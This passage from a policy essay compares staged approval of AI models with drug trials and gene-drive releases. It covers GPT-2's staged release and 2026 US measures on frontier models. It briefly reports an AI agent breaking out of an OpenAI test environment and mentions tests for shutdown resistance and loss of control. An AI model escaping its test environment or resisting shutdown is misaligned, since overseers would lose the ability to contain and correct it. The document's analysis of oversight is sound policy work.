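The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner. The same may be true if regulation can prevent misuse. The most questionable assumption is that society learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Staged release assumes instead that some faults appear only in use. Gans (2024) modelled learning through use and found that it can justify faster adoption, as long as adoption is reversible. The model also has no foreign rival. If another country deploys the same technology and the disaster crosses borders, a cautious country gives up the benefits without escaping the harm.

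### A compulsory trial run

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies something closer to a drug trial. In its model, a developer can sell an AI system to everyone at once or first let a limited group use it, which the paper calls beta testing. Everyone sees the test results, and the developer then releases the system or withdraws it. The developer bears little of the harm to other people and also expects less harm than society does.

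The chance that a test with *m* users produces useful information is

π(*m*) = (*m*/*K*)^*a*,

where *K* is the number of users that would guarantee it and *a* is less than 1, so the first few users are the most informative. If *K* is 10,000 and *a* is 0.5, a hundred users give a 10% chance of learning something and 2,500 give a 50% chance. Each extra user also adds to the harm, so the best test is often smaller than *K*. An optimistic developer will choose one that is too large. With *a* at 0.5, a developer who thinks the information is worth twice as much, relative to the harm, as the regulator does will want four times as many testers.

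Making developers pay for the harm they cause would solve the problem if everyone agreed about the risks, but it can fail when a developer expects less harm than the regulator does. Suppose a release would earn 50, and the regulator expects 100 of damage while the developer expects 20. The developer expects a profit of 30 after paying for the damage, so it goes ahead. The regulator could charge a tax beforehand, adjusted for the developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be more worried than they were to lower their tax.

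Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can get the best outcome by limiting the size of the test and then approving or refusing wider release based on the results, without needing to know what the developer believes. This also works when the developer couldn't afford to pay for the damage, which is another case where liability works poorly. This finding is probably the best theoretical support for requiring approval between stages.

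The result holds only if the first release can be undone. If that release is permanent, the model no longer has a test stage, and the regulator should permit or forbid the system based on what it already knows. That would apply to a "test" that consisted of publishing the weights, but not to a trial on the developer's own servers, which should be even more valuable if the next stage is irreversible.

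The case for testing without liability is also less settled than the case for testing. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, found that regulatory approval alone was not enough and recommended compulsory testing combined with liability. The 2026 version judges outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so in the model the developer is always too optimistic. A real regulator may be too frightened, or may depend on the industry for its information. The model also covers only one country, though the paper concludes that international cooperation is essential when AI does harm across borders.

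### Drug-style approval for AI

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an approval system for AI like the FDA's. Companies would have to convince a regulator that a product was safe before releasing it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) adds that Hinton put the cost of convincing the FDA about a new drug at around a billion dollars, and thought AI companies should face at least a similar requirement. He didn't call for AI development to stop because, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he thinks its benefits to science and medicine are too great.

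A legislative proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* by Hamza Chaudhry, followed on 4 December. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous AI system in the United States, and would ban the most dangerous systems. Including "uses" could close a gap in MacAskill's list, where "deploy" may not cover a company's internal use of a system before release. Drug regulators don't have this problem, since a drug does no harm while it is stored at the company.

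The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions at particular doses, and trials can measure whether it helps. A general-purpose AI model has no such list of uses, so it is harder to say what a regulator would be approving. The regulator would have to test for broad dangers, such as help with weapons or resistance to being shut down, and perhaps approve sensitive uses one at a time.

The main objection is delay. At the FDA's typical lengths, the three phases take from under two years to more than six. If a developer's lead were two years at most, like Magma's, a rival outside the scheme could overtake it before phase 3 finished. Delay also harms people who would have benefited. If a medicine would save 10,000 lives a year, holding it back for two years means 20,000 deaths that it could have prevented. Regulators have a reason to be slower than the public interest requires, because hardly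 anyone can identify the victims of delay, while a regulator who approves a harmful drug such as thalidomide becomes notorious.

Defenders of approval can reply that drug trials take years mainly because diseases develop slowly and bodies respond slowly, while many AI tests take hours. Regulators can also work faster. American and European authorities cleared the first covid vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after trials on people began. Companies had overlapped the trial phases instead of running them one after another, and the trials were still larger than usual.

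This reply works for faults that a laboratory can provoke, but less well for harms that develop slowly, such as workers losing skills they no longer practise or officials coming to rely on a system they have stopped checking. Faster computers won't make those harms appear sooner, just as a bigger six-month trial of Vioxx might not have revealed what happened after eighteen months. A governing body would have to decide which slow harms were serious enough to justify delaying release, and monitor the others afterwards.

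### National gates and shared standards

No international body approves medicines for the whole world. The FDA decides for the United States, and the European Commission decides for the EU on the advice of the European Medicines Agency. A company that wants to sell in both places needs both approvals. Foreign firms comply because they want the customers, so a large market has power over them without a treaty.

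Countries have nevertheless made their tests more alike. In 1990, regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation, which agrees common standards for trials and a shared format for applications. China's regulator joined in 2017. Some regulators also rely on each other's work. Since 2024, Britain's has had a faster procedure for drugs that certain trusted foreign regulators have already approved, though it can still reject them. The American and Chinese governments therefore accept many of the same rules of evidence for medicines, but neither has a say in which medicines the other approves. A similar arrangement for AI would require much less of them than a joint governing body would.

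Separate national approvals also limit the damage from one regulator's mistake. If a single world body had approved thalidomide in the late 1950s, American families would have suffered as German ones did. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, could protect them by withholding approval because a drug mostly harms the people who take it. But a country that refuses an AI system would still be exposed if people elsewhere used the system to attack that country's computers.

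## Gene drives: releases that cannot be recalled

A country that refuses a medicine can keep it from most of its people, but it couldn't keep out a gene drive, because the modified animals would cross the border by themselves. Biologists are developing gene drives to fight malaria and for other uses, and regulators have had to work out how to stage a release when even the first stage may be permanent.

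### How a gene drive spreads

An animal with one copy of a gene normally passes it to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half of the offspring inherit. In the strongest designs, the element copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

Suppose that a fraction *q* of the relevant chromosomes in a population carry the drive. If animals mate at random, *q*² of them have two copies and 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one. If an animal with one copy passes it on with probability *d*, the fraction in the next generation is

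*q*′ = *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)*d*.

For an ordinary gene *d* is ½, which gives *q*′ = *q*, so a rare gene stays rare. For a perfect drive *d* is 1, and the formula becomes

1 − *q*′ = (1 − *q*)².

The fraction of the population without the drive is squared every generation. A drive that starts at 1% passes 90% in the eighth generation, and one that starts at 0.1% does so in the twelfth. For mosquitoes, twelve generations take months. Releasing a tenth as many animals therefore delays the spread by only four generations.

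Real drives would spread less smoothly because they may weaken the animals that carry them, mosquitoes don't mate at random across a continent, and resistance can evolve. WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) describes high-threshold designs, which die out unless a large share of the population carries them at the start. But a low-threshold drive might establish itself from a few escaped insects. Depending on the design, it could shrink the mosquito population or make the mosquitoes unable to carry malaria.

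Scientists have proposed ways to reverse a drive, such as releasing mosquitoes with a version of the gene that resists it. WHO wants any such remedy ready before the trial begins. But the remedy would be a second release of modified mosquitoes, and it might not restore the original population.

### One step at a time

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets a general "step by step" principle for releasing genetically modified organisms. Developers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if the health and environmental effects of earlier steps indicate that the next step is safe. Each release needs a national authority's prior consent, and a product must pass field tests in the ecosystems it could affect before anyone sells it.

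The directive acknowledges that organisms may reproduce, cross frontiers and have irreversible effects, but its rules for products are poorly suited to those risks. If one country's authority rejects a company's application, the company may apply in another country. Once a product is approved, other member states may block it only through a special safeguard procedure. The first approval lasts for a fixed period, which makes sense for a seed that farmers buy every year but would do little to contain a mosquito that keeps breeding after the approval expires.

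WHO's guidance applies the same idea to mosquitoes in four phases. National regulators decide whether a project may move from one to the next.

| Phase | Setting | Main question | Reasons to stop or hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory and indoor cages | Does the modification work, and what else does it change? | It misses safety or efficacy goals set beforehand, or resistance to a drive appears too quickly |
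| 2 | Large outdoor cages or small, isolated sites | Does it still work among local mosquitoes in natural conditions? | Direct evidence of harm to people's health, or results too poor to justify larger trials |
| 3 | A series of larger open releases | Does it reduce infection or disease? | Harm of a kind that researchers and regulators agreed would trigger a response |
| 4 | A national disease-control programme | Does it remain safe and effective in wide use? | Monitoring finds new harm or a loss of effect |

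This sequence works for sterile mosquitoes, and for others whose modification fades from the population when releases end. But WHO concedes that separate phases may be impossible after the first for a drive that sustains itself and spreads widely. It describes the later phases as a continuum of expanding releases, with one strict decision before any mosquito leaves the laboratory. Putting the mosquitoes in an outdoor cage counts as a release wherever the species lives wild, because a torn net could be enough to start the spread.

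The step-by-step principle therefore gives the least protection against drives that can spread from a small release, where protection is most needed. Regulators can refuse to release more mosquitoes, but those already released may still spread the drive. WHO adds that ending a trial without cause after the first small release may be undesirable, because nobody would then observe the longer-term effects.

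Most of the evidence must therefore come before the release, from cages, field surveys and mathematical models. WHO cites a proposed safety standard for release, which requires a well-reasoned case that the mosquitoes will do no more harm to health than wild ones and no more harm to the ecosystem than other methods of mosquito control. WHO also suggests that developers consider releasing a version without a lasting drive first, to gain experience.

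### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, an international research project with support from the Gates Foundation, followed that route. Its team had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012 and on 1 July 2019 carried out Africa's first release of genetically modified mosquitoes, in the western village of Bana. The released males were sterile and carried no gene drive. Springer Nature Communities' *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, by the team's field coordinator, reports that the national authorities had authorised the release and the village had agreed to it.

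The researchers released the sterile males alongside unmodified brothers, then recaptured some of both to compare how long they lived and how far they flew. The modified males died sooner and moved less. These results help in planning later releases, but a release of sterile males can't show how a drive would spread or how losing most of its malaria mosquitoes would affect an ecosystem. Alliance for Science's *WHO issues new guidelines for GM mosquito R&D* (2021) describes the release as part of building local capacity for future trials, which seems a fair account of its value.

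The village's agreement also differed from a patient's consent in a drug trial. In WHO's view, living near a release site doesn't by itself make someone a research subject. Researchers need individual consent to take blood samples, for example, and normally a household's consent to put traps in its home. For the release itself they seek "community authorization" through leaders, meetings and local groups. WHO warns that no single leader can speak for everyone and that there may be no single moment when the community agrees. Often the researchers, who want to go ahead, must themselves judge whether they have listened enough and whether people are broadly willing, which gives them a lot of discretion.

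The next release used males that father almost only sons, again without a gene drive. According to Target Malaria, the project obtained a biosafety permit, an environmental permit and ethics committee approval in July 2025, and the villages at its field sites agreed. On 11 August it released about 16,000 mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*).

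A week later the authorities told the team to suspend all its work, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the project throughout the country. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reported that officials had sealed the buildings containing the mosquitoes and would destroy the remaining samples. Kupferschmidt reported that the halt followed a disinformation campaign and a raid on the project's facilities, and that the government cited a lack of public support. But Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, noted that the ministry gave no clear reason in its announcement.

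The project had every approval it needed, and lost them all within two weeks of the release. Political support could collapse without anyone finding a fault in the mosquitoes, a possibility that a purely technical account of gates leaves out. The government could still reverse its decision because this modification would disappear from the mosquito population over time. With a self-sustaining drive, it might have been too late to undo the release after only a week.

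Burkina Faso has continued to fight malaria by other means. In September 2026 two ministers launched a new round of a national campaign against mosquito breeding sites (Sagbe, *Lutte antivectorielle*, 2026). *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (allAfrica, 2026) gives reported malaria deaths as around 3,500 in 2024 and just under 2,000 in 2025. Neither the small releases nor their cancellation can explain this fall, but the fall weakens the argument that the country has no alternative to gene drives.

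Research has also continued at Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute, which is working on mosquitoes that cannot transmit the malaria parasite, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026). If an African country releases a self-sustaining drive, the mosquitoes may spread to neighbouring countries regardless of what those countries have decided.

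### Who may say no

The main treaty on moving modified organisms between countries is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in 2000. Before anyone first sends such an organism to a country for release there, that country must receive information about it and agree to the import. The importing country can therefore veto a shipment of mosquito eggs, but the protocol doesn't give a neighbouring country the same veto over a release next door, because mosquitoes that fly across the border are not a shipment. For such cases, WHO sees general agreement that neighbours should at least be notified, and recommends consultation or a regional agreement.

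The Protocol belongs to a wider treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. In November 2018, the Convention's members adopted a decision calling on governments to consider a gene drive release, even an experimental one, only if there is a sound risk assessment for the particular case and there are measures to limit possible harm. Where appropriate, indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected should also be asked for their consent. A later Convention document restates these conditions.

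The wording on consent is weak. In the text reproduced by ETC Group (2018), which campaigns against gene drives, communities' consent must be "sought or obtained", subject to national circumstances and laws. A government could argue that it had met this condition by asking, even if the community refused. The condition also gives neighbouring states no explicit veto.

Both sides like parts of the decision. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024) calls it "cautious but supportive", while GMWatch (2018), a group critical of genetic modification, expected the accompanying work on risk-assessment guidance to slow releases further. Governments agreed on the text partly because it left the hardest question, who can stop a release, to national law.

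African countries have some experience of cooperating on a release that nobody could easily recall. In the 1980s, governments introduced a parasitic wasp to control the cassava mealybug, a crop pest, and by the end of 1986 the wasp was established in 16 countries. International institutes checked that the wasps were free of disease and helped to breed and monitor them, but each government decided on its own releases. WHO regards this as a success. However, the countries all wanted to be rid of the mealybug, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen if one of them objected.

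### Putting the permanent step last

A governing body can keep an AI model on servers during the early stages of a roll-out, where it can still withdraw access, and delay publication of the weights until the end or never allow it. The developers of a gene drive have no such option. They can test sterile mosquitoes first, but these cannot pass on their genes, and a gene drive is dangerous to release because it spreads by inheritance.

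The model on the server has the same weights that the company might later publish, so a server trial is a better rehearsal. On its own servers, though, the company can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users, and none of these controls would apply to a downloaded copy. A year without serious misuse might show only that the filters worked. Before approving publication, the governing body would need experts to test a copy without safeguards, with freedom to retrain it for harmful tasks.

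Withdrawing access to a model also doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Malicious software that a user wrote with the model's help keeps running, and a competitor may have used the model's answers to train another. Some early stages would therefore be less reversible than they look. A sensible precaution, suggested by WHO's rule for outdoor cages, is to require the same approval for a test as for a release if the model could escape from the test and keep running elsewhere.

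### Effects that appear only at scale

Releasing a system to a small group first is most useful for finding harms that each user experiences or causes separately, though it has the same statistical limits as a drug trial. It is less useful for finding harms that depend on how many other people have the system.

Suppose that harm arises when two AI agents interact in a market. A million agents can form about 500 billion pairs. A trial with 1% of them, or 10,000 agents, has about 50 million pairs, one ten-thousandth as many. If every pair is equally likely to cause harm, multiplying the trial's results by 100 will underestimate the harm at full scale by a factor of 100.

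Malaria researchers have a similar problem, because changing a few mosquitoes in every village would protect hardly anyone. WHO recommends trials that compare whole groups of people, with buffer zones to keep the modified mosquitoes away from the untreated groups. Another design introduces the mosquitoes at one site after another, so that untreated sites serve as a comparison. A governing body could likewise open an AI system to everyone in one city, or every hospital in one region, instead of to 1% of users everywhere. The body would then be much more likely to see what happens when most people rely on the same system.

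But a trial in one city can't show some of the largest effects, such as how the balance between armies would change, or what would happen if every leading laboratory used the system to build its successor. The governing body would have to judge these effects from models and argument, as regulators must before the first release of a gene drive. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits of gene drives against the risks. That is plainly right, but some of the evidence they would most like to have can only come from the release they are deciding whether to allow.

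### Can local consent license a global risk?

The people of Bana could reasonably accept the release of sterile mosquitoes near their homes, since the insects would soon die out, but they had no authority to accept a self-sustaining drive on behalf of people hundreds of kilometres away. Similarly, a country that hosts a trial of an AI system can accept risks to its own users, but its consent shouldn't be enough to publish weights that people everywhere could download. A weakness of MacAskill's plan for a jointly owned project is that six founding states with enough votes could approve publication for the whole world.

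Requiring every affected country to agree would go too far, because one government could then block a malaria tool that would save lives in twenty others, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. WHO insists that regulators also count the harm of doing nothing, and people who die while a useful technology waits for approval have not consented to the delay either.

A better rule would require broader consent as the effects of a stage spread further and become harder to reverse. The host country's approval could be enough for a trial that it and the developer were able to shut down. Publishing the weights would need the approval of a large majority of states, including many with no share in the profits, and states that voted against would still deserve advance warning and help with their defences. This rule makes refusal more likely at the last step, which is reasonable because the governing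 body can reverse a mistaken refusal a year later but can't take back published weights. Refusal has less of an advantage if a developer outside the scheme is about to publish a similar model anyway.

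## Restricted releases of AI models, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI ran into this difficulty in 2019, when it was releasing its language model GPT-2 one version at a time. Two outsiders released their own equivalent of the largest version before OpenAI did. Since then the leading American developers have mostly kept their best models on their own servers, where they can choose who uses them. In 2026 the US government began to take part in that choice.

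### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a passage of English so fluently that OpenAI feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam, or to impersonate others. OpenAI had trained four versions, the larger of which wrote better, and it published the smallest first.

| Date in 2019 | Number of weights in the published version |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
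| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs that people were misusing the versions already published, and four outside research groups studied GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next 6.72, and the one below that 6.07. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that someone could retrain the model to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time, which it considered too unreliable to use alone. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the largest version.

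That decision no longer mattered much, because two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published a model of the same size on 22 August. They trained it in much the same way, with about $50,000 worth of computing. They caught up in just over six months, while OpenAI's release schedule took almost nine.

OpenAI released a larger model at each stage, but anyone could download each version on the first day and keep it, so the early releases were as irreversible as the last. Each early stage also tested a weaker model than the one released next. The lack of visible misuse was weak evidence, because successful spammers have no reason to disclose which software they used. The credibility scores were more useful. They rose by 0.65 points between the second and third versions but by only 0.19 between the third and fourth, which gave OpenAI some reason to think that the final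 release would add little danger.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the June export controls

By 2026 the fears were much more specific. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown security holes in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic decided by itself, based on its own tests, not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations that make or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix the holes before attackers had a similar model.

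Anthropic used this restricted stage to give defenders a head start, whereas a drug trial tests what a drug does. The company already knew what the model could do, so a good measure of success would be how many vulnerabilities the defenders fixed. The stage also wouldn't end with a decision on general release, because Anthropic didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped instead to release later models of similar ability with better safeguards.

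Mythos Preview also changed what governments were willing to do. Early in June the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep goods such as advanced chips from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its best models. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the department cited national security, and that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline. The episode confirms that a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, even after customers have started using it. But the department had published no criteria for its decision, so Anthropic had no known test to pass to get the restriction lifted.

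On 2 June President Trump had signed a milder measure, an executive order telling federal agencies to design a framework under which companies could voluntarily show the government powerful new models for up to 30 days before a wider release. This was a partial return to the policy of the Biden administration, which had required companies to submit the results of safety tests. Trump had rescinded that requirement on his first day in office.

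A voluntary arrangement gives officials time to examine a model but no power to block its release. After the 30 days, the developer can release it unless someone finds another legal way to stop it. American drug law had a similar weakness before 1962, although it did require drug companies to apply.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, before the framework existed. It agreed to the government's request for a restricted start. On 26 June the company opened Sol to about 20 partners, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI proposed the partners, the government gave its opinion of them, and the list was to grow the following week.

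Sol improved most at finding and exploiting security holes, but OpenAI judged it to be below "critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had also used 700,000 chip-hours, about a month's work for a thousand chips, on automated attempts to find Sol's vulnerabilities. Human testers were to continue for another two weeks.

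The restricted stage ended on 9 July. *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* (Moon, 2026) reported the government's permission the day before, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) described Sol as the first American frontier model to pass through a government access process. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and formally kept the release decision, but in practice it shared that decision with the government because its customers needed clearance from Washington.

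Thirteen days with 20 partners can't have revealed much about the model's rarer faults. Even if none of the 20 had problems, the arithmetic used for drug trials would still allow for problems at as many as about 14% of similar organisations. That result would be even weaker evidence about misuse, since the partners were on the list because the government trusted them. The delay was more useful for keeping the model away from criminals and hostile states while OpenAI finished testing its safeguards. A governing body that wanted to learn from such a stage would need a larger and more varied group of users, and would have to accept more risk.

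OpenAI said it didn't want this process to become the long-term default. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the process "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits on the state's power. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, a government could favour one company over another and claim it was acting for security reasons. This criticism seems right whatever one thinks of the decision about Sol. It would apply more strongly to an international body, since each member state would suspect the others of protecting their own companies.

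The White House changed its approach again on 29 September, when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) described the accord as "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical, summarising its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By then, several of the companies were publicly asking for stricter rules than the government had offered.

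### Testing before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the release. The testers might be a public agency, or private organisations that the government licensed and inspected.

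Limiting the government's power to four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism, would address much of the complaint about the improvised system. Companies would know in advance what could get a model refused. The compute threshold is a weaker part of the plan because, like MAGIC's, it would have to keep falling as methods improve. The power to reverse a release also wouldn't work on open-weight models. Amodei accepts that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stronger measures, but he doesn't want to legislate for that yet.

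OpenAI had published its own framework eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques OpenAI's framework, pointing out that it was most precise about preemption (a federal law overriding state laws) and much vaguer about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. A law that removed state rules at once and left the tests for later would reduce oversight in the meantime. In its summary of the June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic by contrast opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal.

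The companies had also hoped for a testing body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies then planned to set one up themselves, by early 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, which Demis Hassabis also had in mind. The new authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still undecided.

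FINRA is effective mostly because of its government-backed powers. By law, nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong to it. It can fine members or put them out of business by expelling them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI authority without government backing would have such powers only if its members agreed to them by contract, and a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. Such a body could still do useful work on common tests, which a governing body might later adopt.

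Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes furthest toward public control. It calls for a law requiring government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to tests by the developer and independent assessors. It argues that these models deserve direct public scrutiny because their abilities may be new and governments hold relevant secret information. It also wants legislators to decide in advance what the government may do if a capability proves too dangerous for a company to control alone. The measures would start with demands for information and more testing, and could end with limits on computing power or stronger public control. The US government had to improvise in June because it had no such law.

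### A wait before the next model

Restricting public release doesn't limit what a developer does with a model inside the company. This was the gap in MacAskill's list of major decisions, and it has become more important as developers use their models to build better ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

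At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would address this. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block dangerous training. After training a much stronger model, a developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei argues that without the wait, a new model could start improving its successor at once, and the successor could do the same, faster than people could follow.

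Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment, which it may extend. It also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used some of the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

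Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of the waits using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new frontier model delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Between 14 and 60 days, each extra day of waiting adds about two days of delay. If that rate continued, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of around six months per model.

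All of this depends on one model of AI progress. If new AI models are much better researchers than their predecessors, a wait would set a developer back more and slow progress more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejected the 14 days without relying on such a model. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new offer, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

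A more basic problem is that a waiting period ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has found. It gives evaluators useful time to work, but a true gate would keep the model out of research until the evidence was good enough. Amodei also proposes outside tests and a government power to block, which could add that requirement. Without them, a developer could confirm during the 90 days that a model was dangerous and still use it when the period ended.

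### Limits that loosen

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds. To pass one, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

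To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model gives each possible next word a probability. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_N, its perplexity on that text is

exp[ −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N* ].

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

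Perplexity takes little computing to calculate and improves smoothly as models grow, so developers could anticipate when a model would reach a threshold. But it doesn't measure danger. Developers train a model further after it has learned to predict text, for example by rewarding it for completing programming tasks. This can make the model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, which may even get worse. A model can also do more when it has longer to reason or can use other software, neither of which changes its perplexity. The score also depends on which text the testers choose and how the model divides it into pieces, so two companies could compare scores only after agreeing on both. Perplexity might serve as an early warning that a new model needs testing, but a rule that relied on it alone would be easy to get around.

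OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. It does give a realistic account of why a common rule is needed. In September an AI agent broke out of a test environment at OpenAI, and the company suspended work on its strongest models. Constantin quotes OpenAI's statement that it did so "at a real competitive cost".

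| Proposal | What the gate controls | Who would test | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Release of a model above a compute threshold | Government agency or licensed private testers | Government, over four risks |
| Standards Authority, September | Release of a member's model | Auditors certified by the authority | Undecided |
| Amodei, November | Dangerous training, and using a new model to build the next | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | Government, for training; the wait is automatic |
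| OpenAI, November | Increases in capability beyond shared limits | Not named | Not named |
| Microsoft, December | Release of the most advanced models, with limits on automated AI research | Developer, independent assessors and government | Government |

None of these proposals transfers ownership of a model or custody of its weights. Where they specify who could refuse a release, it is a national government. They would therefore give the United States something like its existing system for approving medicines. Microsoft's proposal is the most complete check on release because it combines compulsory tests with a power to act on the results.

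### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan. An established company can afford testers, lawyers and secure data centres more easily than a new one can, so strict rules may protect it from competition. A company that is ahead also benefits if everyone slows down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is similarly suspicious, although he agrees with Amodei that competition encourages recklessness. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Karpf therefore doesn't want the industry to regulate itself.

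Sacks's charge is an argument for fewer rules, while Karpf's is an argument for rules that somebody else writes. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of capture before, but maintained that the company had tried to put caution ahead of speed.

The details of his proposals are a better defence than his intentions. A compute threshold exempts most small companies. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would delay the leading company but not one that is catching up. A company that wanted to entrench itself would be unlikely to design the rule that way. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two more provisions that go against the company's interest. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and obeying the federal rules would not protect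 a company from being sued for harm it caused through carelessness.

A proposal can be too weak even if it isn't a case of capture. Mowshowitz supports both provisions but thinks the practices Anthropic wants others to copy are woefully inadequate. Anthropic recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted 14 itself. The Straits Times attributed this to pressure from investors, who had been able to buy Anthropic's shares for less than two weeks when Amodei published the essay. The Standards Authority is more open to this criticism than Amodei's plans are, because the companies would fund it, choose its chief executive and decide its powers.

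### Evaluators inside the companies

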